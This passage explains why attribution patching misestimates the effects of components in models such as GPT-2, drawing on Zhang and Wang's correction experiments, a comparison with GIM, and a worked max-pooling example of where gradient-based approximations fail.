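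The errors can change which components seem to matter. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved the head up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also tested GIM, which adjusts how gradients pass through local operations such as the softmax. GIM was significantly less accurate than uncorrected attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons, although its developers designed it to find important connections between components rather than estimate each component's effect.

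This suggests that even a perfect rule at one node may not improve the explanation much, because the component's effect depends on what later layers do with its output. In the small example of ReLU(max − 4), the right division at the max likewise depended on the 4 subtracted after it. However, one of Zhang and Wang's results fits their conclusion less well. For neurons, the one-step correction removed 56–67% of the error when they changed the value before the neuron's activation function, but only 2–7% when they changed it afterwards. They attribute this to the network being nearly linear from that point on, which would mean that much of the error for neurons arises locally.

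The second-order correction also assumes a smooth function, and a max isn't smooth. If the 5 in the pool of 5, 4 and 0 falls to 0, the gradient predicts a fall of 5, but the output falls by only 1. All second derivatives at the starting point are 0, so a one-step correction leaves the prediction unchanged. Only a method that follows the change in steps, past the point where the 4 becomes the maximum, can detect the runner-up.
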